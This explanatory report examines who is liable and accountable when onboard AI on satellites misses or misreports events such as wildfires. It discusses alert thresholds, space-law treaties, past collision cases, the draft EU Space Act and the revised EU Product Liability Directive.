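# Accountability for decisions made by AI on board satellites and other vehicles: liability, human oversight and the validation of risk scores

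## What onboard systems decide, and who is involved

Earth-observation satellites photograph the ground or measure its heat or radar echo. For decades they sent this data down for people and computers to interpret. Some satellites now carry an onboard model, which is a trained model that runs on the satellite and whose output can take effect without first being sent to the ground. An early example flew on the European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1, where a small neural network recognised cloudy images so that the satellite did not waste transmission time on them. Newer systems send alerts about wildfires and ships, and at least one satellite has turned towards a target that its own software chose.

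An onboard AI model typically produces a risk score, which is the estimated likelihood of an event, such as a fire in an image. If the score exceeds an action threshold that someone chose beforehand, the system sends an alert or takes some other action. Under the older practice of ground review, people or systems on the ground check the data or the decision before it takes effect. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that onboard AI "may discard data or trigger actions before ground verification". If the system acts mistakenly or fails to send a needed alert, someone may suffer a loss, and several companies, agencies and States will have contributed to the outcome. Aircraft and cars raise the same problem and have a longer record of accidents to learn from. Satellites are harder to oversee because many operators cannot reach them for most of each orbit.

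### Why decisions move on board

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in roughly 95 minutes and has about five minutes of usable contact each time it passes a ground station, according to calculations in *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). *Trabant* (2025) estimates that a typical observation satellite can send down between a few hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes per pass. Large satellites have faster links, but they also collect more data. WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite, can cover up to 680,000 square kilometres a day in scenes of about 40 gigabits each. Its fastest channel carries 1,200 megabits per second, enough to send nine scenes in a five-minute pass. With one such pass per orbit, it could send down about 135 of the more than 450 scenes it can take each day.

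An operator can rent more ground stations, but this adds expense, and low cost is the reason for building small satellites, as *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) points out. Data volumes are also growing faster than downlink capacity, according to *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026).

Analysis on the ground has also tended to come hours or even days after the image, according to IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* (2026), and by then a fire has spread or a ship has left. *OrbitChain* (2025) concludes that analysis relying on ground stations cannot be completed in real time, even with some filtering in orbit. A list of coordinates is small enough for a satellite to pass to another satellite instead of waiting for a ground station. CogniSAT-6, a small satellite with onboard AI from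 the Irish company Ubotica, does this through an inter-satellite network, according to The Engineer's *Ireland's Ubotica claims Earth observation first*. In a test near Singapore, the alerts reached operators in about 20 minutes and the original images days later, according to Exame's *Satélites que pensam* (2026), which takes the figures from Forbes.

The gain in speed can be smaller than that contrast suggests. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) compares processing on dedicated computing satellites with ordinary processing on the ground. For users on the ground, the median delay fell only from 22 minutes to 14, because the finished product still had to wait for a pass over a gateway. There was no gain over a relay that forwards the raw images. The data volume fell much more, from 2 gigabytes per scene to 20 megabytes per product. An operator who skips ground review because of urgency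 should therefore be able to show that onboard processing saves time. If the motive is to save bandwidth, the image needed to check the alert is not sent to the ground.

In the opinion piece *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that human operators will find satellite constellations harder to run as they grow.

### One wildfire alert, from sensor to response

The Munich company OroraTech runs wildfire detection on a constellation of nine thermal infrared satellites. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical part of the chain.

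The first decisions are OroraTech's choices of orbit and sensor, which determine how long a fire may burn before any model has a chance to find it. The company's constellation passes over fire-prone regions about twice a day, around the late-afternoon peak of fire activity. Each pixel covers 200 metres of ground, so a young fire fills one pixel or less.

A small Nvidia computer on the satellite then runs the model over the image in tiles of 224 by 224 pixels and gives each pixel a score. The software skips the calibration that would convert raw sensor readings into physical units, which saves time but adds noise. It also doesn't compare the image with earlier ones of the same place. Sunlight glinting off a reflective surface can resemble a weak fire, and the developers list this as a persistent cause of error. Whoever builds the model controls all of this.

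The threshold also has to be chosen. For their evaluation, the developers used the value that scored best on a separate set of images, on a measure that gives equal weight to the share of detections that are real and the share of real fires detected. They kept that value for the final test. An operator could reasonably want a different threshold in service. A fire service with two aircraft for a whole province has reason to want few false alarms, while a village in dry forest would probably accept many. The threshold is therefore partly a technical setting and partly a judgement about how much weight to give each party's losses, and the operator has to either make that judgement or leave it to the developers.

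If a score passes the threshold, the system sends a message. OroraTech's design target, not a measured delivery time, is less than ten minutes from overpass to "fire event communication". Other companies may own parts of the link and the ground software, so the operator may not fully control this step.

The study does not cover what happens after a fire service, forestry company or power utility receives the message. The recipient decides whether to send a crew, phone a lookout, wait for the next satellite or do nothing. The operator has no say in the response, but what it has told the recipient about the reliability of its alerts will influence the choice.

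OroraTech fills two roles in this chain that other projects divide. Open Cosmos built CogniSAT-6, for instance, and Ubotica supplied the AI. The parties are as follows:

- The maker develops the model or builds it into the satellite or vehicle.
- The operator runs the satellite or vehicle and decides what the onboard model may do.
- The recipient is the fire service, agency, company or other operator that gets the alert and may act on it.
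- The launching State is a term of space law for a State that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can have several.

The person harmed, such as a farmer whose house burns, often belongs to none of these groups and may never have heard of the satellite.

### Three kinds of decision

OroraTech's system makes the kind of decision just described, which is to send an alert, and it is in service on a commercial constellation. A Canadian wildfire project is at an earlier stage. Heydrich, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Canadian wildfire technology through onboard processing and on the ground collaboration* that their models detected a series of smoke plumes while running on a technology demonstration satellite. Ubotica's ship alerts are at a stage between these two. Evertiq's *Ubotica raises $11M to scale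 real-time maritime intelligence* (2026) reported in June that new funding would speed up a commercial rollout. Nolan (2026), in *The future of maritime security, in one observation, over Kharg Island*, gives the company's own account of one pass over Iran's main crude oil terminal. The onboard model located four vessels, three of them the size of supertankers, and the detections reached the ground in minutes, long before the full observation. Software on the ground, rather than on the satellite, then compared the detections with AIS, the radio signal by which ships announce their identity and position, and found that none of the four was transmitting. Nolan adds that a silent transmitter is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. An alert of this sort is a reason to look, and a recipient who treats it as proof is making a further judgement of their own.

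A system can also choose which data to keep, compress or discard. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* reports that recognising cloud-covered images has become one of the most common applications of onboard AI, and can cut the number of images sent to Earth by up to about 67%. Satellite builders now offer such filtering as standard. The Finnish radar company ICEYE announced in November 2026 that every satellite of its new generation will carry an AI processor for filtering and preliminary analysis in orbit, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *ICEYE представила супутники з ШІ*. Nobody receives a message when a filter deletes an image, so these decisions attract the least attention. They are also the hardest to reverse, because an operator can withdraw a false alert but cannot recover an overwritten image of an event that has passed.

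Moving the spacecraft is the least mature of the three, at least where a trained model picks the movement, and the examples so far are demonstrations rather than routine services. In a funding announcement carried by ESA Φ-lab, Ubotica claims the first spacecraft to identify a target ahead and reorient itself to capture it. In November 2026 the company announced a further demonstration, in which a satellite detected a vessel in the Pacific and scheduled an observation by itself, according to NewsBreak's *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026). SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reported in August that the defence company Shield AI and the software company Sedaro had tested what they call an AI pilot on a satellite in low orbit.

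Ubotica's reorientation changed where the satellite pointed but not its orbit. If a satellite turns the wrong way, it only loses the chance to take a picture of something else. Changing orbit uses up propellant and moves the satellite away from where other operators expect it to be, so a mistake can endanger satellites whose owners had no part in the decision.

### Four outcomes, one of them hard to see

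Any system that alerts above a threshold can end up in one of four places.

| | Fire on the ground | No fire on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends an alert | Correct alert | False alarm |
| The system sends nothing | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct alerts and some correct silences into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Correct silence is by far the most common outcome. About one valid pixel in 9,000 showed fire in OroraTech's test images, and the proportion in everyday service must be lower because every scene in the dataset contained at least one confirmed fire. A model that never raised an alert would classify about 99.99% of those test pixels correctly but detect no fires.

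A false alarm leaves the recipient with a message giving a time and a place, so they can go and check. If the system misses an event, people on the ground receive no message. The same is true if there was nothing to report, the satellite was not overhead, the message got lost, or a patch of the image had no usable data (about a fifth of the pixels in OroraTech's dataset were invalid). An investigator needs the original image to tell these cases apart.

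If the onboard model also decides which images to send down, the ones it rejects may no longer exist. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes a design in which the satellite immediately overwrites every frame without a detection above the threshold, so it keeps false alarms but erases misses. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, call the result a "self-blinding loop", in which a model that has become unreliable removes part of the evidence its developers would need to notice and correct the fault.

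If an onboard system misses a fire, people will find it sooner or later, and a second satellite may have recorded it. In one scene that OroraTech compared with data from VIIRS, an instrument widely used for fire monitoring, 33 clusters of fire detections appeared only in the VIIRS data, and some of these may have been misses. But a ship that the system fails to report may never be noticed.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

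Suppose the system misses a fire and the farmer's house burns down. Responsibility lies with whoever had the task of getting the decision right, which could be the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who chose to rely on the system. Accountability is a duty to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences such as losing a contract or a licence. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for the damage, usually with money. The three can fall on different parties. For example, an operator may owe its customer a full explanation but no compensation because their contract excludes it, and a State may owe compensation for damage caused by a satellite that a private company ran.

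Liability comes in two main forms. Under fault liability, the farmer has to show that someone failed to take the care required, for instance that the maker never tested the model on that type of forest, or that the operator knew a sensor was failing and carried on. Under strict liability (space law calls its version "absolute"), the farmer doesn't have to show this, and careful conduct is no defence. The farmer must still prove the damage and its cause. If an alert never came, the cause is hard to prove under either form, because the house might have burned anyway, and a court may first ask whether anyone had a duty to warn the farmer.

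People disagree about who should be accountable for an onboard system's decision. It could be the operator and its State, the maker, or the recipient who trusted or ignored the alert, and some argue that current law leaves victims to bear some losses. People also disagree about how high a risk score must be, and how well tested, before an operator may let a system act on it. A third disagreement is about human oversight. Nobody can approve a satellite's decisions between ground contacts, so people must either accept a slower response and wait for a check, or set limits in advance and review the satellite's record afterwards, if it kept one.

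## The view that the State and the operator answer

Long before any satellite carried a trained model, international space law made the State that launches an object, or lets a company launch it, liable for the harm the object does. The State can then try to recover the money from the operator. The first argument for keeping this rule is that the State and the operator had a choice about the risk, while the people harmed did not. If a satellite falls on a farmhouse, the family inside had no say in the launch, could not inspect the software and may not have used the service. The State could have refused a licence, and the operator could have limited what the onboard model was free to do.

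Another argument for this view concerns incentives. If States and operators were not liable for decisions the satellite made itself, each step they took towards autonomy would reduce their liability, and operators would gain by removing their own staff from decisions.

### Three articles of the Outer Space Treaty

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law, makes States internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether an agency or a private company carries them out. The "appropriate State" must authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) describes the rule as a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them from it. Companies were allowed to operate in space, but States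 had to answer for them.

Lawyers disagree about how far a State's responsibility for private operators extends. On the prevailing reading, a private operator's acts count automatically as acts of its State, which is stricter than the general rule in international law. A narrower reading, for which Pedrazzi cites his own earlier work, would let the State avoid responsibility if it authorised and supervised the company properly and the company acted beyond its control. The difference matters for onboard models because a satellite between ground contacts is beyond anyone's immediate control. But even on the narrower reading, a State would have to explain why it licensed a satellite to act during those intervals.

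Article VII makes a launching State "internationally liable" for damage that the object or its component parts cause to another State or its people, on the ground, in the air or in space. The article does not mention fault. Under Article VIII, the State that enters the object in its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Pedrazzi regards registration as a way of channelling responsibility and liability onto one State, although other launching States can remain liable. The register identifies at least one government that a victim can approach, however many companies were involved in the satellite and its model.

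### What the Liability Convention adds

The Liability Convention of 1972 turns Article VII into a working scheme. "Damage" covers deaths, injuries and other harm to people's health, and property that is lost or damaged. What a claimant has to prove depends on where the damage happens:

- On the surface of the Earth, or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so proof of the damage and its cause is enough.
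- Anywhere else, if the damage is to another launching State's space object or to people or property on board, the claimant must also prove fault by the launching State or by "persons for whom it is responsible".

Pedrazzi explains absolute liability as protection for innocent victims of an activity that is useful to humanity but dangerous. The launching State's only defence is to prove gross negligence or intent on the part of the claimant State or someone it represents, and it loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

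One satellite can have four or more launching States. Suppose a German company operates a fire-detection satellite and an American company launches it from California. The United States is a launching State because the launch was from its territory. On the prevailing reading, Germany is one too, because the law attributes the company's acts to its home State. If the satellite later falls on a house in Portugal, Portugal can claim the whole sum from either State, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other. The two may agree on their shares beforehand. An American whose house was hit could not use the Convention against the United States, because it excludes a launching State's own nationals.

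The Portuguese householder cannot bring the claim either. Only States can, through diplomatic channels and within a year. The State of the victim's nationality has the first right to claim. If it does not, the State where the damage happened or where the victim permanently lives may do so. If negotiations fail, either side can require a three-member Claims Commission, whose award is binding only if the parties have agreed that it will be. Pedrazzi calls this procedure the Convention's main flaw. Victims may still sue in national courts, under the rules those courts apply.

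### The Cosmos 954 claim

By 2008, when Pedrazzi wrote, States had presented only one claim under the Convention. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet military satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear power source, came down over Canada and scattered fragments, some of them lethally radioactive, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The fragments fell on uninhabited land and caused no damage in the strict sense to people or property, so Canada claimed the extra cost of finding and removing them. It argued that the danger had made the land unfit for use and that this amounted to damage to property.

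Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars on 23 January 1979, one day before the deadline. In a protocol of 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay about half of that, but it did not expressly accept liability under the Convention. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space that include the cost of search, recovery and clean-up in compensation. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi gives them great weight in interpreting the Convention.

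The case gives some support to the view that States answer, because Canada's claim under the Convention did not depend on finding out which component failed or who had designed it. But payment came more than three years after the crash and covered half the claim, even though both governments knew whose satellite it was.

### Whether autonomy makes a difference

Canada's claim would have been the same if an onboard model had steered Cosmos 954 into the atmosphere by mistake. Article II of the Convention requires a space object, damage on the ground or to an aircraft, and a causal link between them. How the object came to be there is irrelevant, and an independent decision by the satellite is not a defence. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden concluded in a 2021 article on autonomous space objects that States are absolutely liable for surface damage caused by these objects "irrespective of their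 autonomous capabilities" (quoted in Li, 2025, *Autonomizing Outer Space*).

Li is less comfortable with the result. He argues that autonomous action disrupts the usual chain of causation, and that a State might have to pay for a decision it didn't control merely because it provided the launch site. The causation argument is weak for damage on the ground, because Article II requires a causal link only between the object and the damage. The fairness objection is more serious, but it isn't new. A State that hosts a launch has never controlled how a foreign operator later flies the satellite, and it can demand an indemnity before it allows the launch.

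Fault is harder to establish for damage in orbit. Li points out that a State could deny breaching any standard of care, since the satellite acted by itself. Suppose an onboard model fires the thrusters to avoid a collision that it has wrongly predicted, and the satellite hits another country's spacecraft. Nobody on the ground chose that manoeuvre, but people made most of the decisions that led to it, and the fault of the operator's staff can count as the fault of "persons for whom" the State is responsible. An investigator can ask who allowed the software to fire thrusters without ground review, on what test results, and who chose the action threshold. Someone also decided how many people would be on duty to read messages from other operators, and what would happen if they did not reply. The operator had time to think about these decisions and could have written down its reasons.

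This reply works only if there is a standard for judging those choices. Pedrazzi warns that fault may be very hard to establish because there are no clear standards of diligence for outer space. Even with such standards, if the operator tested the model well, set a sensible threshold and staffed its control room, and the model still erred, there may be no fault to find, and no investigation could then resolve the case in the victim's favour. Some lawyers, including Li, want to amend the Convention for this reason.

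### One collision and one near miss

On 10 February 2009 two satellites collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. Iridium 33 was a working communications satellite belonging to the US company Iridium. Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military satellite that had stopped working years before. The collision, which involved no trained model, destroyed both and left around 2,000 fragments large enough to track.

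The human choices are easy to name. Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit, though no binding rule obliged it to remove one. Iridium could have moved its satellite and did not, but it had received no warning that singled out this approach. A public list of predicted close approaches put the distance at nearly 600 metres, with many other pairs due to pass closer, and an operator that moved its satellite for every such prediction would have been manoeuvring constantly. The fault rule also may not have applied, because it covers damage to the space object of "another launching State". A Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so Russia was arguably a launching State of both satellites.

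Neither government brought a claim under the Convention. The collision is therefore evidence that fault liability works poorly in orbit. Autonomy cannot be the reason, because the rule was already difficult to use when people made all the decisions.

The near miss in 2019 was between Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), and a Starlink satellite operated by SpaceX. According to SpaceX's statement, the two teams exchanged emails on 28 August, when the estimated probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000. This was well below the common threshold for action of 1 in 10,000, and neither team planned to move its satellite. Later data from the US Air Force raised the estimate to about 1 in 590. SpaceX said that a bug in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, and the satellites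 passed safely.

SpaceX had advertised its satellites as able to avoid debris autonomously, but the failure it described was in how it alerted its own staff. Had the satellites collided, ESA's side could have built a case without examining any algorithm. It would have asked why SpaceX relied on one paging system to pass a serious warning to the person on duty, and whether SpaceX could be reached any other way. SpaceX could have answered that ESA knew the risk and was able to move. A tribunal might have found fault on both sides, but it would have had recognisable conduct to judge. Defenders of this view claim that tribunals usually will.

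### A house burnt after a missed alert

These cases concern satellites that hit something or nearly did. Most onboard models, however, only score images. If a model misses a fire and a farmer's house burns down, the farmer's complaint is that the satellite sent no alert. The loss fits the Convention's definition of damage, since a house is property on the surface of the Earth, but it is harder to say whether a space object "caused" it.

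On the narrow reading, the satellite did not cause the damage. Pedrazzi finds that the Convention's definitions mainly concern physical damage from an impact, or possibly contamination that follows one. It is an open question whether harm by other means, such as radio emissions, counts, and in any case the causal link must be sufficiently direct. Here a fire burnt the house. Even a correct alert would have helped only if it had reached the fire service, the service had sent a crew, and the crew had arrived before the wind carried the fire to the farm.

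The broad reading relies on the definition of damage, which does not mention impact, and on the preamble, which promises victims "full and equitable" compensation. If a province has closed its lookout towers because it relies on the satellite service, an error in the onboard model may be the reason nobody responded to a fire, just as a failed smoke alarm can be the reason a family did not wake up. A supporter could add that Canada obtained money for clean-up costs that did not obviously fall within the definition.

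The narrow reading is much stronger. Cosmos 954 stretched the meaning of damage, but the cause was not in doubt, because pieces of the satellite were lying on Canadian soil. Even in the disputed example of radio emissions, the satellite sends out something that does harm. The broad reading would also create a strong reason not to offer fire alerts. Since liability on the ground is absolute, a State whose companies offered alerts could have to pay for fire damage to any foreign house beneath their satellites, however careful the companies were, while a State that had never launched anything would owe nothing.

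A false alarm fits the Convention's text slightly better than a missed fire, since the satellite transmits a message, but a person still decides whether to act on it. So the Convention suits onboard decisions that move a spacecraft far better than those that send alerts or delete images. For a missed fire, the farmer has only a claim under national law against the operator or someone else in the chain, and has to show that the defendant owed a duty to warn. The State's responsibility under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover a missed fire either, because it depends on a breach of an international obligation, and the Treaty contains no duty to detect fires.

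### How States pass the cost to operators

The treaties place liability on States, but the operator runs the satellite and can change its behaviour. National law connects the State's liability to the operator. By March 2026, 13 EU Member States had passed space legislation, according to the Council of the EU's draft EU Space Act, *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026).

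Licensing is the State's first opportunity to set requirements, because the authority can refuse permission or attach conditions. For a satellite with an onboard model, it could ask for test results, the chosen thresholds and a staffing plan. It can also require insurance against damage to third parties, which gives the insurer a reason to ask about the software, since it will have to pay if a software failure causes such damage.

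Through recourse, a State that has compensated another State for damage recovers the money from its operator. The United Kingdom's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims arising from their activities. A French law of 2008 also lets the State recover from the operator, but generally only up to a ceiling. Taxpayers bear the loss above such a ceiling or when a small company goes bankrupt, so the government has a financial motive to supervise operators carefully.

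Recourse of this kind begins with a claim against the State. If the Convention does not cover a missed alert, the State pays nothing and has nothing to recover from the operator, so the possibility of recourse gives the operator no incentive to prevent missed alerts. The licensing authority can still enforce a licence condition against the operator, whether or not anyone has a claim.

### What the draft EU Space Act would require

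The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, matters to this view because it would write down some of the standards of diligence that fault liability in orbit lacks. An operator that ignored a written duty would find it harder to claim that it had taken proper care. The Act would not create a right to compensation, and it would leave insurance to national law.

The Council, which represents the Member States, has worked from a compromise text that its presidency circulated on 30 March 2026. Under that text an EU operator would have to:

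- subscribe to a free collision-avoidance service, which the EU's space surveillance partnership would run;
- be able to manoeuvre any satellite whose orbit rises above 400 kilometres, and respond without delay to a serious collision alert;
- share its satellites' predicted positions one day before a planned manoeuvre, or as soon as possible if its avoidance system is automatic;
- keep a contact point that can respond within 8 hours, day or night, for satellites in low Earth orbit, and within 24 hours for higher orbits;
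- tell the service without delay what it did in response to an alert.

The operator and the service would also agree, when the operator subscribes, on the level of risk that triggers an alert. The threshold would then be a documented choice that an investigator could examine later. If two manoeuvrable satellites risked colliding, their operators would try to agree on which should move, and the service would recommend a course of action if they could not. The manoeuvre would have to reduce the risk to a tenth of the threshold or less, take the fullest possible account of crewed vehicles and avoid creating unreasonable new risks.

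Constellations of 100 or more satellites would have to be designed and run so that collision avoidance can include automated processes. Automation would therefore be legally expected in large fleets, and an operator could hardly use it as an excuse.

The rules would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the EU, so a failure like the one SpaceX described in 2019 could become a breach. The 8-hour limit is generous, though, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about five times in that period, and the collision-avoidance provider must have someone available within one hour. The Commission could fine a foreign operator up to twice its gain from an infringement, or up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if neither the gain nor the loss avoided can be calculated. The fine would go to the EU budget, not to the owner of a damaged satellite.

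The European Parliament's industry committee adopted its own version of the EU Space Act on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. The same majority backed opening negotiations with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. The main changes described in that article and in a law firm's summary, WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), concern companies' costs and market access more than collision avoidance.

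| | Council text of 30 March 2026 | Parliament committee, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for certification | 12 months, with the possibility of suspending the clock | Certain applications count as approved if the authority misses the deadline |
| Environmental footprint | Assessment over the whole life cycle, with an exemption for in-orbit demonstration missions | Common method stays, but small and medium-sized companies are exempt |
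| Cybersecurity | The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, plus parallel rules for operators outside it | Integration into NIS2 |
| Foreign operators from countries with equivalent rules | Access after a Commission decision on equivalence | Decisions last four years, renewable for one, and depend on reciprocal access for EU companies |

A State would still have its duties under Article VI if a satellite were approved by default because officials ran out of time. The State could therefore be accountable for a satellite whose safety file nobody had finished reading.

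The committee's vote did not make the proposal law. According to the committee's draft report (European Parliament, 2026), Sweden's parliament had objected that the proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to Member States what they can do adequately themselves. UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* reports that US officials met the Member States' negotiators in Brussels on the day of the vote to oppose the proposal. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act*. The position that governments agreed on 4 December was on a separate proposal about the EU's space agency, according to Europa Press' *Los 27 acuerdan mejorar la capacidad de respuesta ante amenazas*.

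Liability is among the unsettled points. According to the Council of the EU's progress report of 8 May 2026, every Member State still had a reservation on the text, and delegations wanted to know how the Act would affect their States' obligations under the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention. Under the March text, the State where an operator has its main establishment would certify and supervise the operator's satellites, and other Member States would have to accept that State's assessment of their safety. France could therefore launch a German company's satellite from French Guiana, rely on Germany's assessment of its collision-avoidance system, and still be liable as a launching State if that system failed.

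## The view that the maker answers

A farmer harmed when a satellite misses a fire has no claim under space law, but in the European Union may have one against whoever built the onboard model. The argument for holding the maker liable is that it chooses the training images and the tests the model must pass, and decides how much noise to accept in exchange for speed. If the model fails over peatland because the training images contained none, the maker was best placed to know, since the operator receives only a file of numbers that no engineer can inspect for gaps.

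The maker can also fix the fault most cheaply, because it can send one corrected version to every satellite that carries the model. It can insure against claims and spread the premium over all its customers, while the farmer bears the whole loss at once. If the maker has to pay for misses, it also has a reason to look for them before launch.

The EU accepted a version of this argument for ordinary goods in 1985. Under its product liability rules, injured people must show that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. This avoids the main weakness of fault liability in orbit, which is that a model may err even when everyone has taken proper care.

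### When the new rules start, and where

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law. A farmer cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Each Member State had to transpose it (write it into national law) by 9 December 2026. With a few exceptions, national rules may be neither stricter nor milder than the Directive.

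The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, though some law firms give a date one day later. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* repeats that wording. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December 2026". Without the correction, neither law would have covered a product that reached the market on 9 December, because the 1985 law continues to apply only to products from before that day.

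At least five of the 27 Member States have adopted laws implementing the Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and described Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands as the furthest advanced of the rest. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Latvia's parliament adopted its law two days later, according to the Saeima's announcement, *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces*. Bulgaria has released draft amendments for public consultation, according to 24 Chasa's *Обезщетение ще има и за дефектен софтуер, ако ни навреди*. Ireland had not yet published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In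 a State that is late, victims have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

The United Kingdom may follow. Its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

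### Who counts as the manufacturer

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here as it stood shortly before publication, settles this by naming software in the definition. The recitals, which are numbered explanations at the head of the law, say that software counts whether it sits on a device or customers reach it through a network. They also treat providers of AI systems, as defined in the EU AI Act, as manufacturers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so a satellite maker that starts from a freely published neural network takes on responsibility for it.

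A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. OroraTech fits the last description because it is both maker and operator. If a defect in Ubotica's AI made CogniSAT-6 defective, a victim could claim the full amount from either Ubotica or the satellite's builder, Open Cosmos. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. An operator can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the model without the original maker's involvement and then putting it into service.

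One condition fits satellites badly. Manufacturers are not liable if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the definitions of both terms refer to the Union. A company that builds a satellite for itself and first switches the model on in orbit could argue that it did neither. The farmer could reply that the company runs the service from Munich for European customers and uses the software there. Although the drafters evidently did not have satellites in mind, the farmer's argument seems better, because the Directive covers software on a distant server and an orbiting computer is not very different.

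### Whether an alert is a product or only information

The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, along with the content of files such as e-books. This follows the approach of the EU Court of Justice in *Krone* (2021), which concerned a health column in an Austrian newspaper. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held, under the 1985 law, that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its inaccuracy was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object.

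An operator could use *Krone* to argue that an alert feed is a series of statements about where fires are, and that a wrong statement is merely bad information. The comparison is reasonable for a false alarm but weaker for a miss, where the software failed to recognise a fire in an image and nobody received a false statement. In *Krone* a person made the mistake and the newspaper printed it, whereas here the product made the mistake. A smoke alarm also only informs people, and the recitals use it as an example of a product.

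A feed can also count as a "related service", a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. Suppose a fire service's dispatch software needs the satellite feed to map new fires. If the software's manufacturer supplies the feed or has agreed to its use, the feed is a component of the software, and the Directive covers it. If the same alert reaches the duty officer by email, it is probably a service in its own right, which the Directive does not cover.

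It would be odd if the farmer's rights depended on how the fire service reads its messages. The farmer's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the onboard model than the feed, because the model is software under either arrangement. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the new definitions, so this argument is not settled law.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, not companies or public bodies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover property used exclusively for work.

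| Loss | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The farmer's house burns down | Yes |
| The fire destroys a car that the farmer uses for both family and farm | Yes |
| The fire destroys a tractor that the farmer uses only for work | No |
| A forestry company loses its timber | No |
| A fire service pays for a wasted flight after a false alarm | No |
| An onboard filter deletes an image that a customer needed for its business | No |

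Each "yes" still depends on proving that a defect existed and that it caused the loss. An insurer that has paid for the house can take over the farmer's claim, and it can better afford a long lawsuit than most farmers can.

Because of the exclusions, product liability encourages makers to prevent misses but does little to discourage false alarms. A missed fire can burn houses and injure people, so it can lead to claims, but most of the cost of false alarms falls on organisations that cannot claim under the Directive. A maker that wants to avoid claims therefore has a reason to recommend a low action threshold and leave fire services to deal with the extra false alarms.

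### Is a detector that misses some fires defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular victim expected. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider whether it failed to fulfil that purpose.

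This last factor gives the farmer a strong argument. People buy a wildfire detector to prevent fire damage, and this one didn't prevent it. A household smoke alarm that missed one fire in ten would be defective even if its leaflet disclosed that rate, because, according to the European Union's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

But failure to prevent damage is only one of several factors in deciding whether a product is defective, and the public cannot expect as much from a satellite that passes over twice a day as from a smoke alarm. Any detection threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable will also miss some fires. The farmer also cannot prove a defect merely by showing that a competitor has a better detector, because the Directive does not allow that to be the sole reason for finding one.

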